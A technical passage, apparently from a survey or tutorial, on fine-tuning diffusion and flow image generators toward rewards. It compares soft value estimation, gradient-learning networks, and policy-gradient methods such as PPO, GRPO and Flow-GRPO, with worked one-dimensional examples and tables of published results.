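The optimal sampler shifts each reference step by σ_t²∇v_t/α, so a differentiable model of the soft value function v_t would be enough to steer sampling. This would work for black-box rewards too, because a developer could train a network on observed rewards and then differentiate it. Uehara and colleagues call learning the value function the potential drawback of value guidance, since it can be hard in high-dimensional spaces. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this learning "notoriously unstable", citing earlier papers, and design their method in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* to avoid it.

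### The soft Bellman recursion

The optimal step is the reference step reweighted by exp(v_{t−1}/α), and the best achievable reward-to-go from x_t is α times the log of its normaliser. This gives the soft Bellman recursion

exp(v_t(x_t)/α) = E_ref[exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) | x_t], with v_0 = r.

Applying it twice gives

exp(v_2(x_2)/α) = E_ref[ E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_1] | x_2 ] = E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_2],

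because averaging the averages for each x_1 gives the overall average. Repeating the substitution recovers the defining identity of the soft value at every noise level:

exp(v_t(x_t)/α) = E_ref[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t].

The optimal sampler no longer appears in this formula, so we can estimate the soft value by running the frozen reference model from x_t many times and averaging exp(r/α). In most reinforcement-learning problems, learning the best policy's value requires searching for that policy. In the one-dimensional example with α = 0.1, the average is 0.0146 at t = 0.5 and x_t = 0, which gives a soft value of 0.1 × log 0.0146 ≈ −0.42. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood uses the same identity without fitting v_t.

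### Regression on exponentiated rewards

The identity turns value learning into a prediction problem. One runs the reference model many times, records each noisy state with the final reward of its rollout, and trains a network h to minimise the sum of

(exp(h(x_t, t)/α) − exp(r(x_0)/α))².

The conditional average minimizes squared error, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, h converges to v_t. Uehara and colleagues note that the noisy states can come from any sampler that covers the space. The completions, however, must come from the reference model. A 50-step rollout supplies a training pair for each of its 50 noisy states.

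The target exp(r/α) is very noisy. In the example, 84% of the average at x_t = 0 comes from the 2.6% of completions that land above 1.38. The variance of exp(r/α) is 36.5 times the square of its mean, so reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 3,600 rollouts from that state. It would take about 110 with α = 1 and about 24,500 with α = 0.01. A network needs fewer rollouts per state because it pools information from similar states.

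A 10% relative error in exp(v/α) corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in v/α, the quantity the sampler uses. With α = 0.1, the error in v is only about 0.01, so it understates the error that affects sampling.

The regression is hard when the reward varies a lot relative to α. The number of pixels does not matter directly. If r/α is normally distributed across completions with standard deviation s, the variance of exp(r/α) is e^{s²} − 1 times its squared mean. Estimating that mean with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 170 rollouts for s = 1 and about 810,000 for s = 3.

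The squared error also gives little weight to states with low value. At t = 0.5, exp(v/α) is 0.18 at x_t = 1 but only 0.0002 at x_t = −1. If the network predicts 0.002 at x_t = −1, the squared error rises by only 0.000003, but the implied v is 0.22 too high. Training will hardly correct this mistake, even though guidance matters most at x_t = −1.

Some image experiments use settings at which the exponentials can't be computed in standard 64-bit arithmetic, which overflows near e^709. Adjoint Matching fine-tuned on ImageReward with α = 0.00008, where a score difference of 0.1 would multiply exp(r/α) by e^1250. Subtracting the highest reward prevents the overflow, but then almost every target rounds to zero. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) recommends changing the regression target because of this scaling problem. Dropping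 the exponential and regressing r(x_0) on x_t gives stable targets, but the network then learns the hard value function.

Mou's theoretical analysis is more encouraging, since it reduces fine-tuning to supervised regression with fast statistical rates. These rates describe how quickly the error shrinks as the data grow, provided the function family can represent the value function well. They do not guarantee that a given image network can do so, or that the constants are small enough for a realistic number of rollouts.

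### Soft Q-learning

Soft Q-learning uses the recursion to avoid the rare, extreme targets. It trains the value at x_t on the network's own estimate of the value at x_{t−1} instead of on the final reward. This is called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning. The value changes much less over one small step than the reward does over a whole rollout. For the step in the example that lands at t = 0.5 with mean 0 and variance 0.02, about 22 draws of the next state are enough to estimate exp(v_t/α) to within 10%, provided v_{t−1} is correct. These draws need no new reward evaluations.

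*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) gives a version that fits the exponentiated value at each noise level to the exponentiated value one denoising step later. It collects rollouts from the pretrained model once, then repeats the regression, using the previous round's network to compute the targets. Reward information moves only one step towards the noise in each round, so a 50-step sampler needs about 50 rounds. Fitting the noise levels in order from the clean end avoids these repeated rounds.

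Uehara and colleagues instead take the logarithm and fit v_t to

α log E_ref[exp(v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α) | x_t].

(The paper's final formula omits the factor α before the logarithm.) This target has a more manageable range, but the average inside the logarithm is an integral over all next states. Estimating that average from a finite sample biases the target downward, because the logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. With only one sampled next state, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the regression returns the hard value function.

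Bootstrapping also accumulates errors. If the estimate of v_{t−1} is wrong by at most e everywhere, a target for v_t computed exactly from it is also wrong by at most e. The recursion therefore doesn't amplify errors, but each new fit adds its own. Errors of 0.01 in each of 50 fits can add up to 0.5, which is more than the soft value in the example. Only errors that vary between states at a given noise level matter, because a constant error disappears from the gradient.

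Finer steps make each fit easier but require more of them. Finer steps also make it harder to tell good next states from bad ones, since the differences in value between them shrink. Continuous-time q-learning deals with this by learning the rate at which an action changes the value per unit of time, which stays meaningful as the steps get smaller. It still has to learn a value function over all noisy states.

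Fitting a value function does not by itself provide a way to sample. Uehara and colleagues point out that putting an estimated v into the formula for the optimal step generally gives an unnormalised distribution. One therefore has to use the estimate as guidance during sampling, or as weights when training the generator to imitate sampled steps.

### Scoring the average clean sample

The cheapest estimator requires no value training at all. It scores the Tweedie estimate:

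v_t(x_t) ≈ r(E_ref[x_0 | x_t]).

Approximating the soft value function with the reward at a single predicted clean sample takes one network evaluation, and a differentiable reward then supplies the gradient. Uehara and colleagues describe this shortcut as widely used in guidance methods, but warn that its error can be large and does not shrink with more samples, because it replaces the whole distribution of completions with a single point.

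In the example at t = 0.5, the Tweedie estimate equals x_t, so the shortcut gives the slope −(x_t − 2), while the soft value has the slope −(x_t − 2)/6. Tilting the reference distribution at that noise level by the shortcut gives a mean of 1.67 instead of the correct 0.91. At every noise level in this example, the shortcut's slope is too large by a factor of 1 + c_t/α, where c_t is the variance of the completions. The factor is 1.12 at t = 0.1, 6 at t = 0.5 and 10.9 at t = 0.9. With α = 1, the factor at t = 0.5 would be only 1.5.

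Two approximations contribute to such errors. The first is scoring the average sample instead of averaging the scores, and the difference between the two results is the Jensen gap. At x_t = 0, the average sample scores −2, while the average score is −2.25. The second is leaving out the exponential, which would raise −2.25 to −0.42. In this example, the Jensen gap at t = 0.5 is 0.25 for every x_t, so it does not affect the slope, and the whole factor of 6 comes from leaving out the exponential.

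Lee and colleagues tested one-step estimates of this kind on two-dimensional data with three clusters, where they could compute the correct value gradient. The estimates were severely biased at high noise levels. The reward was linear, so the reward of the average sample equaled the average reward and there was no Jensen gap. The bias must therefore have come mainly from leaving out the exponential.

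The Jensen gap matters more when the average sample is implausible. For the two clusters centred on −2 and 2 with standard deviation 0.5, a reward of −(|x| − 2)²/2 is highest at the two centres. From x_t = 0 at t = 0.5, completions go to one cluster or the other and score −0.18 on average. Their mean is 0, which the generator almost never produces, and it scores −2. The same error can occur with an image reward early in sampling, when the mean is a blur of several possible layouts.

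### Accurate values and inaccurate gradients

Guidance needs the slope of v_t, and a network can predict values well but get the slope wrong. A learned approximation of the reward can have the same problem. If we estimate v_t at two states 0.1 apart, using 3,600 independent rollouts for each, each value has an error of about 0.01. The slope between them then has an error of about 0.14, while the true slope at x_t = 0 is 0.33. Reducing that error to 10% of the true slope would take about 130,000 rollouts in total. Moving the two states further apart would reduce the noise, but the estimate would then miss any curvature between them.

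A small error in v guarantees a small error in its slope only if the error cannot wiggle quickly. On the real line, if the error is at most e and its second derivative at most C, both in magnitude, the slope is wrong by at most √(2eC). With e = 0.01 and C = 1, this bound is about 0.14. The true soft value is usually smooth at high noise levels because it averages over many completions. An equally smooth network could therefore have a reliable gradient, but squared error on values does not penalise rapid wiggles between the training points.

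High dimension makes both problems worse. If a network's slope is wrong by 0.01 in each of the 16,384 coordinates of a Stable Diffusion state, the gradient error has length 1.28. The training data also cover less of the relevant region. At t = 0.5, the optimal sampler's mean in the example lies 1.29 standard deviations from the reference mean. With 100 independent coordinates each shifted by this much, the distance is 12.9 standard deviations, and practically no reference rollout passes through the states the optimal sampler visits. This is one reason to start rollouts from states that the current generator has reached and let the reference model complete them.

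The network must also work at every noise level. Near pure noise, a state has little influence on the final sample, so the slope is small and hard to detect. In the example, the slope at x_t = 0 falls from 0.33 at t = 0.5 to 0.022 at t = 0.9, where the exponentiated rewards are still noisy enough to require about 1,300 rollouts for a 10% error. These small slopes still affect sampling because the memoryless schedule multiplies the slope by σ² = 18 at t = 0.9, but only by 2 at t = 0.5. The resulting push at t = 0.9 is 60% as strong as the push at t = 0.5, and any error in the slope is multiplied by 18 too.

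### Training a value network in VARD

Dai and colleagues show that a learned value function can be a useful training signal. VARD's network, which predicts the final reward from noisy states, first trains on reference rollouts without an exponential, so it learns the hard value function. To fine-tune the generator, VARD takes one sampling step, evaluates the value network at the new state, and backpropagates through the value network and that one step. It also penalises the squared distance from the step that the pretrained model would have taken. (In the printed objective this penalty has the wrong sign.)

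The design of the value network made a large difference. For preference scores, Dai and colleagues first tried a small multilayer network, similar to the one in an earlier method that used a value function only to stabilise training. It predicted the scores of noisy states poorly. They then turned the reward model into the value network by fine-tuning it with LoRA. This needed only eight updates on batches of 32 before they began fine-tuning the diffusion model. To predict the file size of compressed images, they trained an image network with 11 million parameters for 3,000 updates. For protein structure, they trained a network of about 42 million parameters for 2,000 updates, and saved time by using a database of known proteins instead of generated ones.

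They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the preference score HPSv2 and tested it on new prompts. The comparison figures for ReFL and DRaFT come from earlier papers, and all of these methods trained on 160,000 generated images.

| Method | Average HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.2695 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| VARD without KL penalty | 0.3575 |
| VARD | 0.3589 |

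VARD fine-tuned the image generator only on the last 10 of 50 steps, so the result does not test the hardest part of value learning. In those steps, noise makes up at most about a quarter of the variance under Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule. Dai and colleagues chose them because preference scores and file size depend strongly on fine detail.

The protein experiment, which increased the number of beta-sheets, is better evidence for early guidance. A protein's large-scale structure forms in the early steps, so Dai and colleagues trained all 50 steps. They did not check the network's gradient against a known value gradient in either case. Even a perfect hard value function would miss the tilted target when rewards vary widely relative to α.

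Dai and colleagues say VARD's main limitation is that it depends entirely on the accuracy of its value network. Training this network also takes extra GPU memory.

### Scoring a sharper prediction in SQDF

Kang and colleagues keep the one-point approximation but use a consistency model to get a better image to score. A consistency model is a network trained to reach the end of the deterministic sampling path in a single evaluation, and its predictions are sharp even at high noise levels. Their method, SQDF, draws a noisy state from a buffer of earlier samples and takes one step with the current generator to x_{t−1}. The consistency model then maps x_{t−1} to a clean image, and SQDF backpropagates the gradient of that image's reward through both the consistency model and the generator step.

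The consistency model predicts one possible outcome, the endpoint of the deterministic path, although Kang and colleagues describe it as giving a more accurate average clean sample. This helps when the reward model cannot evaluate a blurred image, but it still omits the average over completions. In the example at t = 0.5, the endpoint is 1.41x_t, so the reward's slope at x_t = 0 is 2.83. The Tweedie shortcut gives 2, which is closer to the correct 0.33.

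In Kang and colleagues' ablation on the aesthetic score, the full method reached 7.87, and a version without the consistency model reached 7.10. The version without it produced slightly more diverse images (0.62 versus 0.58 on a measure based on the image-similarity model DreamSim), so part of the gap in aesthetic score may be because it stayed closer to the pretrained model. Replacing the consistency model with two ordinary sampling steps worked much better than using the Tweedie estimate. With four steps, training became unstable, which they attribute to high gradient variance.

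SQDF also multiplies the reward by a discount γ^{t−1}, which weakens the signal at noisier steps. Without the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but training started more slowly, and prompt matching and diversity fell sharply. Kang and colleagues justify the discount by arguing that early steps have little influence on the final sample. Lee and colleagues disagree because early steps often fix an image's content. They interpret the discount as a way to weaken the signal where the reward estimate is unreliable. The example supports their interpretation, because the factor that would exactly correct its Tweedie slope, α/(α + c_t), falls from 0.89 at t = 0.1 to 0.17 at t = 0.5 and 0.09 at t = 0.9.

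SQDF performed well when Kang and colleagues treated the aesthetic score as a black box with a limited number of queries. Both SQDF and the comparison method, SEIKO, used a trained, differentiable stand-in for the score. SEIKO backpropagates through the sampler with a KL penalty. "Bootstrap" and "UCB" are two ways of adding a bonus where the stand-in's predictions are uncertain. Kang and colleagues used ImageReward only to check whether the images still matched their prompts.

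| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO-UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| SQDF-UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |

A biased value estimate can therefore be a very good training signal. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of that estimate, because SQDF also uses the buffer and the discount. The comparison also does not support the claim that learned value functions are unstable, because none of the methods in the main experiments relies on one for its gradient.

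### Learning the gradient directly

A network can also output the vector ∇v_t itself, so that nobody has to differentiate a fitted value. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) does this in a method called Residual ∇-DB. The "DB" stands for detailed balance, a condition from the theory of GFlowNets, which are networks trained to sample in proportion to a reward. For a diffusion sampler, it follows from taking the logarithm of the optimal step:

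log p_opt(x_{t−1} | x_t) − log p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) = (v_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − v_t(x_t))/α.

Differentiating with respect to x_{t−1} removes v_t, and the right-hand side becomes ∇v_{t−1}(x_{t−1})/α. Training the generator to satisfy this equation therefore requires only a value gradient. Residual ∇-DB approximates that gradient with the reward gradient at the Tweedie estimate, scaled down at high noise levels, plus the output of a learned correction network. The method can also add a backward loss based on the derivative with respect to x_t, but Lee and colleagues found that this loss destabilised training unless its weight was negligible.

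*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method, VGG-Flow, for deterministic samplers. The KL penalty is undefined for these samplers, so VGG-Flow penalizes changes to the velocity v_θ by (λ/2)∫‖v_θ − v_ref‖² dt. Its value function is the highest reward minus penalty that the sampler can still achieve along a single path. This is not the soft value function, because it does not average over completions, and the method is therefore not guaranteed to reach the tilted target.

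VGG-Flow trains its gradient network with two losses. The first matches the output to the reward gradient at zero noise, and the second makes it satisfy the true value gradient's differential equation at every noise level. The second loss is a form of bootstrapping in continuous time. As in Residual ∇-DB, the network only learns a correction to the damped reward gradient at a one-step prediction of the clean image. The generator then learns to shift its velocity by the estimated value gradient divided by λ.

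Liu, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 separately on three rewards, with 400 updates per method. Their diversity score also uses DreamSim, but its scale is 100 times as large.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | HPSv2 | Diversity | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.99 | 23.12 | 0.280 | 22.42 | 21.81 | 27.81 |
| ReFL | 10.00 | 5.59 | 0.387 | 14.08 | 23.19 | 17.71 |
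| DRaFT | 9.54 | 7.78 | 0.376 | 15.05 | 23.00 | 19.03 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 22.34 | 0.359 | 14.11 | 22.78 | 19.70 |
| VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.12 | 0.386 | 18.40 | 23.21 | 20.93 |

On HPSv2 and PickScore, VGG-Flow nearly matched the best reward and kept more diversity than the other fine-tuned models. On the aesthetic score, it gained less than ReFL and DRaFT but avoided their collapse in diversity. On PickScore, it did worse than the other three methods on a separate measure of distance from the pretrained model's images. These results show that the whole method works well, but not how much the learned correction contributes.

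A gradient network can also be trained without reward derivatives. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) trains a network on the difference between the guided and the original velocity. Its targets weight the velocities of sampled paths by exp(r/α)/Z(x_t). A second network learns Z(x_t), the average of exp(r/α) at each state x_t. This avoids differentiating any value network, but the weights are as noisy as in the value regression. At x_t = 0 in the example, their variance is again 36.5 times their squared mean.

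### Correction networks that stay near zero

In 2026, Lee and colleagues used the original code for Residual ∇-DB and VGG-Flow, with the aesthetic score, to compare the length of the learned correction with that of the damped reward gradient. The correction was negligible throughout sampling in both methods. They then removed the correction networks and repeated the training with three random seeds. Training took less time, and the balance between reward and either diversity or closeness to the pretrained model stayed about the same.

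Their explanation is that the networks receive too little supervision. The main loss requires the correction to be zero at the clean end, and a network that has learned this tends to output zero at other noise levels too. This explanation fits VGG-Flow less well, because its second loss applies at every noise level. That loss may be too weak, or 400 updates may be too few, but the measurements do not distinguish between these possibilities.

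A correction near zero would be harmless if the damped reward gradient were already accurate. We can check the gradient's accuracy for VGG-Flow in the one-dimensional example, where the method's control problem has an exact solution. The table uses λ = 0.1, x_t = 0 and the damping factor (1−t)² that Lee and colleagues list for VGG-Flow.

| Noise level t | Exact slope | Damped reward gradient | Correction needed |
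|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.62 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.02 | +0.12 |

At t = 0.5, damping removes most of the error, since the undamped gradient is 2. At t = 0.9, it shrinks the gradient too much, and the correction would need to be six times as large as the damped gradient. Lee and colleagues also prove that an exact correction would remove the bias of both methods, provided that Residual ∇-DB evaluates it at states from the optimal sampler. The near-zero outputs therefore show that these two training procedures fail to learn the correction, not that it is unnecessary or impossible to learn.

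When Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2.1, with prompts that test an image's content, the original VGG-Flow balanced reward against drift from the pretrained model slightly better than the version without the correction network. However, the original needed about twice the GPU memory and much more time, and its results varied the most between seeds. Diversity was about the same for both versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that better bootstrapped or consistency-based targets might keep such networks from collapsing. Their measurements do not cover VARD, whose network must predict the full value and receives an observed reward as its target at every noise level.

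## Policy gradients and PPO

Policy gradients avoid learned value gradients by using the zeroth-order estimate, which multiplies the observed reward by the noise drawn at each step. The basic estimate is unbiased but has very high variance, which researchers have put much work into reducing. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO alone.

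### The gradient of a chain of draws

For a whole rollout, the score-function formula uses the sum of the steps' log-densities. The starting noise drops out because its density does not depend on the weights, which leaves

∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[r(x_0) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)].

Each gradient in the sum is again ε_t/σ_t times the derivative of μ_θ. The software can reload each stored state x_t, rerun the network on it and differentiate that one evaluation. Activation memory therefore does not grow with the number of steps.

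A KL penalty adds a cost k_t(x_t) = ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2σ_t²) at each step. The noise drawn at step t cannot change the costs of that step or of earlier ones. Multiplying those costs by the noise gives zero on average, so we can leave them out. What remains is the reward-to-go R_t = r(x_0) − α Σ_{s<t} k_s(x_s), and the gradient of the penalised objective is

Σ_t E[R_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − α ∇_θ k_t(x_t)].

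The last term is there because the weights also affect the cost of step t directly.

### Stein's identity

The formula contains no derivative of the reward, yet it estimates the same value gradient as backpropagation. The reason is Stein's identity. For standard normal noise ε and a smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

E[f(ε) ε] = E[∇f(ε)].

In one dimension, the normal density φ has the derivative −εφ(ε), so integrating f(ε)εφ(ε) by parts moves the derivative onto f.

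Now fix x_t, and let V_{t−1} be the hard value function of the current sampler. Applying the identity to f(ε_t) = V_{t−1}(μ_θ + σ_t ε_t), whose gradient is σ_t ∇V_{t−1}, gives

E[r(x_0) ε_t/σ_t | x_t] = E[∇V_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) | x_t].

We can write r(x_0) on the left because its average given x_{t−1} is V_{t−1}. Noise that points in a good direction is followed by higher rewards more often, so weighting the noise by the reward recovers that direction. The left side still equals the derivative of the average reward with respect to the step's mean even if the reward has a jump.

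Lee and colleagues present this result as an unbiased estimate of the value gradient in the KL-penalised problem, but their proof covers only the hard value function. To estimate the soft value gradient, one would have to replace r(x_0) with the reward-to-go and take rollouts from the optimal sampler.

In the one-dimensional example, the zeroth-order estimate has much higher variance than backpropagation. We consider the step that lands at t = 0.5 with mean 0 and variance 0.02, and let the reference model complete the rollout. Both methods estimate the average slope of V, which is 2. The zeroth-order estimate r(x_0)ε/σ has variance 376, or 116 after subtracting the average reward, while backpropagating through the remaining steps gives variance 0.52. Even with the average reward subtracted, the zeroth-order estimate therefore needs about 220 times as many rollouts for the same precision.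 Halving the variance of the step's noise raises the 116 to 222.

Cutting the same path into finer steps raises the variance of each step's estimate, but the noise in the whole weight gradient grows less, because a change in the network's output moves a shorter step less. For a flow model, the higher variance and the smaller movement roughly cancel when we add up the steps.

### Variance and the number of dimensions

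In the one-step generator x = θ + ε from the first section, the first-order estimate had variance 1, and the zeroth-order estimate had variance 21.75, or 10.5 with the average reward as a baseline. Suppose we now generate d independent coordinates and add up their rewards. To estimate the derivative for one coordinate, the zeroth-order method multiplies its noise by the total reward, which includes the rewards of the other d − 1 coordinates. Each of these has variance 4.5 and adds only noise, so the variance becomes

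10.5 + 4.5(d − 1).

The first-order variance stays at 1, because differentiating the total removes the terms from the other coordinates. For a Stable Diffusion state, which has 16,384 coordinates, the zeroth-order variance is about 73,700. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true derivative then takes 1.8 million samples.

However, fine-tuning does not need a separate derivative for every coordinate, because one weight in a network influences many of them. Suppose a single weight shifts all d coordinates by the same amount. Its true derivative is 2d, and the zeroth-order estimate with a baseline has variance 8.5d² + 2d. The relative error hardly depends on d, so about 210 samples give 10% precision even with 16,384 coordinates. The first-order estimate is still far better, since its relative error shrinks as d grows. But the example shows how a policy gradient can train an image generator.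 It can find a direction that changes the reward of the whole image, though it finds fine adjustments to single pixels very slowly.

### PPO step by step

A plain policy gradient is valid only for rollouts from the current weights, so each batch allows a single update. Sampling is expensive, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) takes several updates from each batch:

1. Run the sampler with the current weights, now called the old weights. Store the states, the step probabilities and the final rewards.
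2. Compute an advantage A for each rollout, the reward minus a baseline.
3. For each stored step, compute the probability ratio ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t).
4. Update the weights to increase the average of min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1−δ, 1+δ) A) − α k_t. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1−δ to 1+δ.
5. Repeat the last two steps a few times on the same rollouts, then discard them and sample again.

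At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of ρ_t A is the ordinary policy gradient. In later updates, clipping stops changes that have gone far enough, and taking the minimum still allows corrections. With A = 2 and δ = 0.2, a step whose ratio has reached 1.5 contributes min(3, 2.4) = 2.4. This is constant, so training stops making the step more likely. With A = −2 and the same ratio, the step contributes min(−3, −2.4) = −3, which still depends on ρ_t, so the update makes this bad step less likely.

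The signs in PPO's clipped objective are easy to get wrong. The algorithm in the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues minimises a cost, the negative reward plus a KL term, but it uses the minimum from the reward-maximising version where a cost needs a maximum. With a cost of 2 and the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, a ratio of 1.5 gives min(3, 2.4) = 2.4. This is the clipped value, which has no gradient, so a bad step that has become more likely gets no correction. At a ratio of 0.5, the formula gives the unclipped value, min(1, 1.6) = 1, so training keeps reducing the step's probability without limit.

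### From DDPO to GRPO

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treated each denoising step as a decision with a computable probability, so policy gradient methods could be applied to diffusion models. Earlier reward-weighted training had treated generating the whole image as one decision. The paper's method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), has a plain version that makes one update per batch and another that uses probability ratios and clipping. DPOK, from the same year, added a KL penalty.

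Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, omit the penalty, citing the DDPO paper's finding that it made no difference to final performance. Liu and colleagues' results with Flow-GRPO suggest that this depends on how performance is measured. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on GenEval, scored 0.95 with or without the penalty. But on separate prompts, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it.

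PPO often uses a trained value network as its baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek researchers introduced for language models in 2024, uses a group of samples instead. It generates G images for the same prompt and gives image i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Computing advantages this way removes the need to keep a value network in memory. Every step of a rollout gets the same advantage. The clipped objective is otherwise the same as PPO's, and recent methods such as *AdaGRPO* (2026) still start from it.

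### How many images per prompt?

Gupta and colleagues' method, LOOP (leave-one-out PPO), also samples K images per prompt, but the baseline for each image is the average reward of the other K − 1. They chose this because including the image's own reward biases the estimate. That bias is harmless because subtracting the full group mean gives exactly (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out advantage, which shortens the gradient (by 25% with four images) without changing its direction. More importantly, LOOP does not divide by the standard deviation.

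Stable Diffusion 2 was fine-tuned separately on each reward. The colour, shape and texture rewards are scores from T2I-CompBench, which checks whether objects have the attributes the prompt gives them. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient.

| Method | Images per prompt | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | – |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 0.644 | 0.533 | 0.636 | – |
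| REINFORCE with baseline | 1 | 0.635 | 0.535 | 0.666 | – |
| DDPO | 1 | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 6.68 |
| LOOP | 2 | 0.679 | 0.575 | 0.694 | 6.73 |
| LOOP | 3 | 0.752 | 0.622 | 0.735 | 7.12 |
| LOOP | 4 | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 7.71 |

The comparison holds the number of training prompts fixed, so LOOP with K = 4 generates four times as many images as DDPO. It shows that sampling more images per prompt helps, but not that doing so is a better use of the same computing time.

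Gupta and colleagues were surprised that LOOP with two images did no better than DDPO, but a variance calculation makes this less surprising. They state in their proof that averaging K rollouts divides the variance by K², but for independent rollouts the factor is K. The leave-one-out baseline is also noisy, which raises the variance again. When noise dominates, the variance is 1/(K−1) times that of one rollout with a perfectly known baseline. Two images therefore give the same variance as one such rollout, three give half and four give a third. DDPO subtracts a running average of each prompt's past rewards, which can already be close to a known baseline.

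### Which steps are noisiest

Lee and colleagues estimate how the variance changes along the path. For K continuations from the same x_t, the variance of the estimated guidance ∇v_t/α is approximately, in each coordinate,

(1/K) (σ_t / (αΩ_t))².

Here Ω_t measures how far the step's mean moves when the score changes by one unit, and the formula assumes rewards are scaled to a variance of about 1. With the memoryless schedule, Ω_t equals σ_t², so the variance is 1/(Kα²σ_t²). For steps of equal length, it is 9 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.5, and 81 times as large as at t = 0.9. The variance is highest at the late, nearly clean steps because the sampler adds little noise there to learn from.

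The formula treats the spread of the rewards as the same at every step, which is reasonable when the baseline is one number per prompt. By the late steps, however, x_t has largely determined the reward, so the product of the reward and the little remaining noise mostly reflects how good x_t already was. A baseline equal to the average reward from x_t would remove this part without causing bias. In the one-dimensional example, the variance of the reward is 4.5, but its variance around this baseline is 4.45 at t = 0.9, 2.4 at t = 0.5 and only 0.06 at t = 0.1. Such a baseline would therefore help most at the late steps, where the formula predicts the most noise.

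A value network can supply this baseline. VGPO, one of the methods that Liu, He and Li survey, trains one to compute a separate advantage for each step. DenseGRPO instead scores a one-step prediction of the clean image before and after each step and credits the step with the difference in score. According to the survey, this raised PickScore to 23.1, from 22.5 with Flow-GRPO. These predictions are inaccurate at high noise levels, so the credit for early steps is less reliable. The remaining option is to run several continuations from the same state.

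### Adding noise to a flow model

A flow model's deterministic sampler has no step noise, so there is nothing to multiply the reward by, and PPO's probability ratios are not available either. (Weighted-likelihood methods that need no step probabilities avoid this problem.) Flow-GRPO makes the sampler stochastic. In the form given by *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), with the step size h written out, the new step is

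x_{t−h} = x_t − h v_θ − (hσ²/2t) ε̂ + √h σ ε,

where ε̂ = x_t + (1−t)v_θ is the model's estimate of the noise contained in x_t. The sampler takes the usual step, removes some extra estimated noise, and adds fresh noise.

Liu and colleagues set σ² = a²t/(1−t). With a = 0.1, training was slow because the images in a group were too similar to learn from. Raising a to 0.7 made training faster, but raising it further to 1.0 did not help. Too much noise ruined the images and reduced the reward to zero. The memoryless schedule corresponds to a = 1.41. At a = 0.7, the sampler adds only a quarter of the memoryless schedule's noise variance, so some initial-value bias remains.

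Flow-GRPO also sampled images in 10 steps during training and 40 in normal use. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward, presumably because a rougher image is still good enough to rank against others for the same prompt. Reducing the number to five gave no consistent further gain. Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. Training a model to draw two to four objects also raised its accuracy at drawing five or six from 13% to 48%.

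At about the same time in 2025, DanceGRPO applied GRPO to image and video generators. DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO all use the same value-gradient estimate in Lee and colleagues' framework, with one full rollout for each noise draw. *Neighbor GRPO* instead trains on deterministic paths with a contrastive objective, so it needs no added noise.

### Noise in fewer steps

When every step adds noise, the reward depends on all of the draws, so noise from the other steps makes each step's estimate noisier. MixGRPO adds noise only within a window of steps that moves along the path during training, and it trains only those steps. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) uses such a window over early steps to train a model that removes background noise from speech. G²RPO, also covered by Liu, He and Li, adds noise at only one randomly chosen step.

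TempFlow-GRPO combines this idea with branching. It continues from the same state at a given step with several noise draws and finishes each continuation deterministically. The continuations share everything before that step, so differences in their rewards come only from the draws. Lee and colleagues list six continuations per step and an extra weight proportional to σ_t, which reduces the influence of the noisy late estimates.

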